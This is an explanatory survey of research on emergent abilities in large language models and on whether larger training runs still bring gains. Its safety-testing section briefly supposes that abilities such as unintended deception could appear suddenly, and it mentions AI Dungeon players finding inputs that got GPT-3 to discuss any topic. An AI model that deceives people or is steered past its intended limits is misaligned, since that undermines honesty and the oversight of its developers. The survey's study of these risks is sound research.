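Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. For example, prompting LaMDA models to write out their reasoning improved results on math word problems only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

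### How common the pattern was

BIG-bench offered the widest survey. Quanta Magazine reports that 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and that larger models did steadily better on most of them, while on others scores stayed near zero and then jumped. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the project rated tasks on "linearity", meaning how steadily scores rise with scale, and "breakthroughness", the degree to which scores improve only once models reach a critical size.

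Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand, using a count of 210:

| Shape of the curve | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 | General knowledge, unit conversion, simple arithmetic |
| Near chance, then a rise | 67 | Unscrambling words, logical deduction, spotting figures of speech |
| Flat for every model | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move, multistep arithmetic |
| Other | 40 | Tasks with too few questions, or on which larger models did worse |

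The number of emergent tasks depends heavily on which models were available. GPT-3 or LaMDA performed above chance on only 25 of the 67. The other 42 emerged only with PaLM, so they would have looked flat a year earlier. Wei and colleagues therefore regarded the 45 tasks that were still flat as candidates for future emergence.

The sorting also required judgment about what counts as "near random", and two of the researchers made these decisions together. Berti and colleagues list identifying chemical elements in the periodic table as one of BIG-bench's breakthrough tasks, but Wei and colleagues put it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

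The type of task also didn't help much in predicting where performance would improve suddenly. Analogies and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic had a fairly low share, even though the most famous example is an arithmetic task.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

The definition combines a claim about the shape of a curve with a claim about what people could have forecast, and either can be true without the other. Water boils abruptly, but anyone who knows the boiling point can say when. A slow improvement can also surprise everyone if all the models tested so far were too small to show it.

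The evidence that abilities appear suddenly is uneven, because developers trained few large models and left wide gaps between them. Two-digit addition is a strong case because GPT-3's score rose by 44 percentage points with less than twice the compute. MMLU is a much weaker case because Gopher's score rose by about 35 points over a 39-fold increase in compute, with no model in between. A steady climb of 22 points for each tenfold increase would give the same result, and the smooth formula that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted can rise that fast. This weakness affects how many abilities count as emergent, because Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* takes 51 of its entries from MMLU's subjects.

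The scores of the six smallest GPT-3 models gave almost no indication of how well the largest would do at three-digit addition. A power law drawn through the scores of the smallest and sixth-smallest models predicts about 4% for the largest, which actually scored 80%. The 13-billion-parameter model, which used about a fourteenth of the largest model's training compute, would have been a warning, since it got 8% of these sums right and more than half of the two-digit ones. But it would not have allowed a usable forecast, because extending the curve at its latest slope takes the score far past 100%.

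Experts can misjudge why scores stay flat as models grow, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was the model's design, because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

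Training compute alone does not determine the scale at which an ability appears. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. They do not claim that any ability requires a particular amount of compute, so the thresholds they report are less useful for forecasting what the next family of models can do.

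### Why abilities might appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues admit that they have few compelling explanations. One candidate is that some tasks require several steps to succeed together. Suppose that a problem takes five steps and any mistake spoils the answer. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of a right answer grows like this:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of a correct final answer |
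|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A model could improve steadily at each step of a problem while still getting almost every final answer wrong, and then start getting most of them right. Critics use this point to argue that the scoring method creates the jump. Wei and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation, but note that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so they don't require a long answer that one mistake could make wrong. They also measured the loss of LaMDA models on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss improved even while the scores were close to random, so the small models were learning something, but the researchers had no straightforward way to tell from the loss when the scores would rise.

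A second possibility is that some tasks need a deep enough network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and a problem that takes a certain number of consecutive steps may need at least that many layers. A model with too few layers would then keep failing, however much text it had trained on. For tasks that depend on knowledge, the limit might instead be memory, because a model needs enough parameters to store the facts. Both intuitions are plausible, but Wei and colleagues did not test them by varying depth or memory separately.

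### What it means for safety testing

Developers can test a small model cheaply before they train or release a large one. But if abilities can appear suddenly, the small model's failure at a dangerous task may be little evidence that the large one will also fail. For example, if three-digit addition were dangerous, developers testing the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have seen it succeed less than 1% of the time, while the largest model, trained with 26 times the compute, would have succeeded 80% of the time. A developer worried about such an ability has to test the large model.

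None of the abilities in these studies was dangerous, so the argument that dangerous ones could appear suddenly rests on analogy. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this, but see no reason why harmful abilities could not appear in the same way. The possibilities Wei and colleagues mention include unintended deception and the writing of harmful content. Results from small models can also lead to forecasts that are too pessimistic. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones. Small Gopher models did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version, but the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

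Ganguli and colleagues argue that because loss is predictable, a developer can justify spending heavily on a larger model without knowing which abilities it will gain. Testing the finished model may not reveal them all, because people can give it an almost unlimited range of inputs. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, for example, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

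## Whether the jumps lie in the model or in the scoring

Wei and colleagues accepted that all-or-nothing scoring might explain some of the jumps they had collected. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring was the main explanation. According to the paper, models' outputs improve smoothly with scale, and a jump appears when researchers score those outputs without giving credit for nearly right answers.

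### One wrong token spoils the answer

Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L, while the loss per token is −ln p. For an answer of 30 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers fully right |
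|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall without a break, but perfect answers stay rare until p passes about 0.9.

The same algebra gives −ln(accuracy) = L × loss, where L is the length of the answer. If the loss on a task follows a power law in compute, then so does −ln(accuracy), and this is the formula Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark scores. The longer the answer, the larger the model at which accuracy rises steeply.

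Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, so p^L is only an approximation. They add that small test sets make the jump look sharper. On a test of 2,000 problems, the number used for GPT-3, a model that solves one problem in 10,000 on average has an 82% chance of getting none right and appearing unable to do the task.

### Removing and creating jumps

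To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-3 family two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and the curve became smooth. More test problems showed that even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly in line with p^L.

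The choice of models weakens this test. OpenAI's public versions had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where the original two-digit addition scores had jumped. The largest model used 26 times the compute of the next largest, so a sudden rise between them would look much the same as a gradual one.

Applying p^L in reverse to the original three-digit addition scores gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy. If each answer has three digits, a score of 0.9% implies that the model gets each digit right about 21% of the time. Across the six smallest models, the implied accuracy rises from 11% to 21% while compute grows 53-fold. It then reaches 44% in the next model, which used less than twice the compute, and 93% in the largest. These estimates are rough because some sums have four digits and GPT-3's tokens do not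 line up with digits. Still, they suggest that exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump but did not create all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results for models they could not query. They found signs of emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases used either exact match or an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. That figure should be compared with the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

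The count of 5 also depends on a cutoff. To measure emergence, the researchers divided the total rise in a score by its typical change between neighboring model sizes, and they required a ratio of 100. Berti and colleagues object that this is very strict. GPT-3's three-digit addition has a ratio of about 320, but its two-digit addition, one of the sharpest jumps on record, has a ratio of only 33 and would not count.

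Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and found that the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of pictures rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a success required labeling several characters in a row correctly.

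These experiments prove that the choice of metric can produce a jump. Whether it produced the reported jumps is a separate question, and the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones look like mirages. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer put it more strongly, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

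But users often need the whole answer to be right. A 30-token command fails if even one token is wrong, so when p goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of usable commands goes from 4% to 74%. That is a real jump for the user. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the outcome a policymaker cares about may itself be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's argument still matters for forecasting, because anyone tracking p could have seen the jump coming.

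### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of compute.

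Models of different sizes scored about the same once they had reached the same loss. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better). The same threshold appeared with both metrics.

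The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but that improvement is misleading. A model with no information about the answer scores 0.75 if it gives each of four options 25%. If it instead puts 70% on one option at random and 10% on each of the others, it averages 1.02. It can improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by spreading its probabilities evenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared, but part of that smooth improvement could have come from this effect.

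Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat up to the threshold and then climb gradually rather than jump. Even so, extrapolating from the flat part can't predict where the climb will begin. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They also did not try continuous metrics on GSM8K, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the pattern there.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the flat part of the curve, before scores jump. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As models grew, results on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved for good. Results on the hardest questions got worse before they improved. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall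 score barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where results on the easy questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in five other question sets.

They suggest that a hard question often contains a trap that only a somewhat capable model can fall into. One MMLU question asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question asked which way heat does flow.

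Some of the pattern might come from how the questions were sorted. If small models tend to pick option A whatever the question, the "easy" group will contain a disproportionate number of questions whose answer is A. As that tendency varies between models, accuracy on the easy and hard groups will move in opposite directions, even if the models' underlying ability stays the same.

Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models did not. However, they located the threshold by eye in the full data and chose the shape of each curve after seeing the pattern it was meant to fit, neither of which a forecaster could have done in real time.

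### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) give the most practical explanation of the MMLU jump in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task is their term for using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the pretraining text. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the benchmark's own questions. They consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

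They split 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model, which means training it briefly further, on the same task data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After that, they found no significant difference between the older and newer models.

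Equal scores after fine-tuning might only mean that fine-tuning hides real differences, so they also fine-tuned a copy of each older model and compared the copies with the untouched originals. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had outscored the older ones, and the gap disappeared again when both groups received further task training.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. Testers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by comparing the probability a model assigns to the text of each possible answer, and newer models had no advantage under this method. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models did much better than older ones. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each answer's text closed the gap there. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but had not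 necessarily learned more of the underlying facts.

The adjustment greatly changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2. The Pythia models, a public research series, did no better than guessing at any size. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same line. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

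For the older models, MMLU scores normally started to rise at around 10²² operations. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, scores started to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Scores had become much more predictable even though the metric was still plain accuracy. Changing the metric had not had this effect, since MMLU scores still rose sharply under the Brier score. Snell and colleagues likewise found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remain under a continuous metric.

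Much of the MMLU jump, then, probably comes from the model learning to connect what it knows to the letters A to D. This is a real change in the model, though a much less interesting one than suddenly acquiring knowledge of 57 subjects. But it can't fully explain the loss threshold. Du and colleagues also tested their models on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, and those scores improved smoothly from the start. They suspect that MMLU's threshold comes from its difficulty. GSM8K also has a threshold, even though it has no answer options.

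The remedy needs task data and extra computation for every model tested. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) still recommends it as a default part of benchmarking.

### Forecasting a jump from models that still fail

Snell and colleagues used the same effect to predict jumps. They took models that scored at chance on a task, fine-tuned them on it, and saw the corner in the curve move toward weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the position of the corner, measured in pretraining loss, by

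E(D) = k × (ln D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary model with no fine-tuning would start to succeed, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

They fitted the formula to snapshots saved during the training of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the corner was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later snapshots to measure how early they could make a forecast. The forecast worked on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less. The factor was only 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

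A warning at a factor of four in compute is useful but short. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had about 14 times the training compute of the next-largest model in its series, so none of the smaller models was close enough for such a warning. As Snell and colleagues point out, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered a factor of 1,000, but small models already showed that ability.

An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. Snell and colleagues tried their method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the largest in the series, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test this prediction. They also do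 not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one.

### Luck between training runs

Nearly every curve discussed so far is based on one training run at each model size. A run depends on its random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

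At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trains one model per size will usually see the most common result for each size, and so will see a jump. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose results rose suddenly with size and another whose results rose steadily.

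The runs still fell into two groups under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, instead of exact match. The jump is therefore real for a given model, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance. There was also a minimum size, since no run succeeded with fewer than three layers. At three layers some suddenly did, though most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that.

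Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so the team instead reset the last layers of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models to random values in 80 different ways. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model fell into two groups. Some scored near 0% because the model failed to give a valid answer, and the others scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached about 25% or better, and the sudden step was again learning the answer format.

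*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the randomness between seeds in the Pythia models. It also reports that altering a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, can make an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would.

Other studies found that seeds mattered much less, mostly because they used broader measures. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average over many benchmarks varied by only half a point across three seeds, yet the measured benefit of a training method on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports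 large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though HellaSwag scores stayed fairly stable. Claims of emergence are nearly always about single tasks, whose scores can vary between seeds even when the average is steady.

### Jumps during reinforcement learning

The benchmark score has no effect on what a model learns in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the score is often the reward, so all-or-nothing grading can cause a jump in the model itself. With the 30-token answer from before, a model at p = 0.80 succeeds about once in 800 attempts, which gives training almost nothing to reinforce. At p = 0.90 it succeeds about once in 24, so useful feedback arrives 34 times as often and learning speeds up.

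*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified setting. On long problems the reward stays near zero, and the few rewards come mainly from lucky guesses, from which the model learns nothing. Once skill on shorter problems carries over, success on the long ones rises quickly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which training makes single steps more reliable and, because the steps' success probabilities multiply, success on problems with many steps rises suddenly.

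Experiments show the same pattern. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models of 4 and 14 billion parameters practiced programming problems for a long time while hardly any of their programs passed every test, and then the pass rate surged. The paper takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. But a measure that counts only programs passing every test would also hide any gradual progress before the surge. The term "grokking" fits only loosely here, because *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves it for models that master their training data long before they do well on new data, and this surge was on the training problems.

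Scoring the same model in two ways can separate some of these effects. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model during training and counted a problem as solvable if any of 1,024 attempts succeeded. The share of solvable problems rose early and then levelled off, while the success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. Most of the later gain therefore came from more reliable performance on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

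*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares a strict score, which requires the answer in a set format, with a lenient one that does not. Short training mainly taught the model the format. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, which was a smaller gain but reflected better reasoning. With the strict score alone, the two gains would have looked like a single improvement.

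### What would settle it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. The evidence supports both conclusions. Researchers would need a better experiment than most of those run so far to classify any particular jump.

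They would need many models spaced closely in compute, especially around the rise. Snapshots from a single long run can fill gaps with little extra compute, at least where models with the same loss have the same abilities.

Each size would also need several seeds. If one run in five learns the task, five runs have a 33% chance of all failing, while twenty have a chance of about 1%.

Researchers should then score the same outputs with both an all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one, on a test large enough to detect rare successes. A model must not be able to improve its continuous score just by becoming less confident, which rules out using the Brier score alone. Fine-tuning a copy of every model on the same task data would show how much of the rise comes from learning the format.

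Finally, researchers should publish a forecast before anyone trains the larger model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, whereas Snell's team and Wu and Lo tested their methods on models that already existed. If a forecast based on token probabilities correctly predicts where exact-match scores start rising sharply, the jump was in the scoring. If the continuous metric also stays at chance and then starts improving at a point nobody predicted, the jump was in the model. If runs of the same size split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, the forecast should be a probability of success, which a developer who can afford only one large run cannot check.

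## Whether larger training runs still bring large gains

A developer can be sure that a larger model will be better and still doubt that it is worth the money. The power law for loss implies shrinking returns, because each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the one before and removes a smaller absolute amount of loss. It is harder to say how much ability each increase adds. Nobody repeats the largest training runs as experiments, so most of the evidence comes from a few models trained with far more compute than their predecessors.

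### The argument that returns are shrinking

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), accepted most of the optimists' case but disputed the pace of progress. nost agreed that loss would keep falling with more compute, perhaps to the floor set by the unpredictability of text. A model at that floor would have a large share of human abilities, since predicting an advanced mathematics textbook perfectly takes advanced mathematics. But the abilities people care about might need one more tenfold increase in compute or a hundred such increases. They might even all lie in the last small part of the reducible loss, where differences are too small for an ordinary test set to detect.

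Optimists answered that GPT-3 was plainly more capable than GPT-2, so the pace had to be fast enough. But on most of the tasks in its paper, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model one five-hundredth its size that had been fine-tuned for each task. Either prompting hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little. Prompting could also exaggerate the gain from scale, because a bigger model is better both at doing a task and at guessing from the examples in the prompt what the task is. In nost's view, scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, and larger models would be very useful but still weak at abstract reasoning.

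nost published the draft unfinished, with a note withdrawing full support for some of its claims. The forecast about reasoning has failed. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 analysis of public test results, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a score of 97.6% on that year's US mathematical olympiad. That doesn't refute the argument about pretraining, because developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning. De-noising can also matter more than the word suggests, because gains in the reliability of single steps multiply over a long task.

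The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long predicted that pure scaling, meaning more data and more compute, would run into trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he declared in *Hot take* that he had been right. He said the model still hallucinated and made stupid errors, and on some measures barely beat Anthropic's latest model. He found xAI's similarly huge Grok 3 just as underwhelming. To Marcus, this looked like a wall, or at least "massively diminishing returns".

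### GPT-4.5 against GPT-4

GPT-4.5 is a fairly good test of pretraining because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. It had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses that OpenAI used five times the parameters and twice the data, but says this is not based on leaked information.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected the first results in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and Aider's benchmark tests programming in several languages. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI.

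| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Aider score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 23.1% | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | 37.1% | 45% | 138 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 80.3% | 60.4% | 141 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 44% | – | 143 |

GPT-4.5 scored far higher than GPT-4o on both tests, but o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 by a clear margin at programming. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token.

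Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to GPT-4.5, found its gains real but hard to point to, saying that "Everything is a little bit better". He had felt the same about GPT-4 two years earlier, at a hackathon where people struggled to find prompts on which it clearly beat GPT-3.5. He then ran five public polls comparing answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and voters preferred GPT-4o in four. Five polls are weak evidence, and OpenAI's own comparisons favored GPT-4.5 between 57% and 63% of the time. Interconnects suggests that OpenAI may have trained the latest GPT-4o on outputs from GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4o already had some of the gains from the larger training run, and comparing the two models understates the value of that run.

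*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* replies that people were using the wrong comparison. OpenAI had improved its models many times between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, mostly by means other than size, so users saw only the last part of the gain. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the essay uses eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their training methods were probably similar. The essay fits a line relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute and extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and ten times as many for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line.

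Epoch AI's scores provide a rough check using different data. The compute ratios below come from parameter counts, because Meta trained the models in each family on about the same number of tokens.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 9× | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
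| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 6× | 125.5 to 129.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10× | 126.2 to 137.6 | 11 |

A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models rises about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line to GPT-4.5's assumed compute gives a score of 135, and GPT-4.5 scored 138, so the essay's conclusion holds up. But the gain per tenfold increase is smaller among the larger Llama models, as the pessimists would expect. The scores are too uncertain to settle whether gains are shrinking, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (120 to 127) and the largest model (125 to 131) overlap.

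GPT-4.5 was therefore both a disappointment and roughly in line with the trend. Ten times the pretraining compute raised the score by about 11 points. Marcus was right that this looked poor for the price, but if added compute had stopped helping, the score would have been well below the trend line.

### Reasoning models and the price of a gain

By the time GPT-4.5 came out, developers had a cheaper way to improve models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, has an ECI of 142, four points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

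Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods could replace about nine tenths of pretraining. In its illustrative example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, the developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This would reduce the total from $202 million to $22 million, excluding the cost of experiments.

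DeepSeek's models show the effect of post-training without any estimate of compute, because the Chinese company built four releases on one pretrained model and varied only the post-training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the ECI in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1 scored 140 a month later. An improved V3 then scored 137, and an improved R1 scored 142. Post-training alone added nine points, nearly as much as GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4 from ten times the pretraining compute.

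According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's o3, one of Epoch's examples, scores 21 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. At 11 points per tenfold increase in training compute, tripling the compute accounts for only about five of those points. The other sixteen came from better methods and data, and from o3's long reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference compute.

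Scaling up post-training adds little to total training compute only while post-training is small. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger adds 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining to equality in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected growth in post-training to slow within about a year and developers to return to larger training runs overall.

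### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well tested as the one for pretraining loss. In the largest public study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-curve as compute increases and levels off at a ceiling below 100%. Some choices in the training recipe raise the ceiling, but many only change how quickly a run reaches it, so a recipe that looks best in a short run can lose in a long one. With a stable recipe, the team fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly forecast the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

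A ceiling of this kind applies to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A developer who reaches it can't keep making progress by running the same training for longer, and needs a better base model, better methods or new problems to train on. Interconnects notes that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models, so a large pretraining run that looks unimpressive at first may prove useful later.

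The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic about how much compute further gains require. From charts that OpenAI published for o1, he estimated in 2025 that a developer must increase reinforcement-learning compute about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. This is compatible with the cheap early progress that Epoch AI described, because reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could multiply it many times at little cost. Ord's estimate comes from one model's results on competition mathematics, and developers have changed their methods since.

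### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations, citing its ability to attack software. It was reportedly larger than the company's Opus models, but Anthropic has not published its size or training compute. Outsiders have guessed from what they know of Anthropic's total computing supply that training took about 10²⁷ operations, four times the figure assumed for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's long-running trend for the largest training runs gives roughly the same number for that date, so even if the guess is right, the run was not unusually large for its time.

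Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the ECI that uses different benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Anthropic confirmed in the model's system card that the gains were above trend and attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but did not say what those factors were.

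Compared with other companies' models, the jump looks smaller. *How good is Mythos?* reconstructs Mythos Preview's score on the public index from the benchmarks Anthropic reported and gets 160.4, one month ahead of the trend for all developers. Replacing one flawed programming benchmark and adding a few others raises the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. Across the two versions, the ranges run from one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead. The model's best results came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions it may have partly memorized. The analysis also dates Mythos Preview by its announcement but all other models by their general release, which makes it look further ahead of the trend.

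Epoch AI's own figures are consistent with this. It gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, a score of 162.5. A line through GPT-5's fixed score of 150 that rises 14 points a year gives 161.7 for that date. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 has the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, plus safety filters that pass some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filters did this in about 8% of tasks in one outside evaluation, so the underlying model may be slightly stronger than Fable 5's score indicates.

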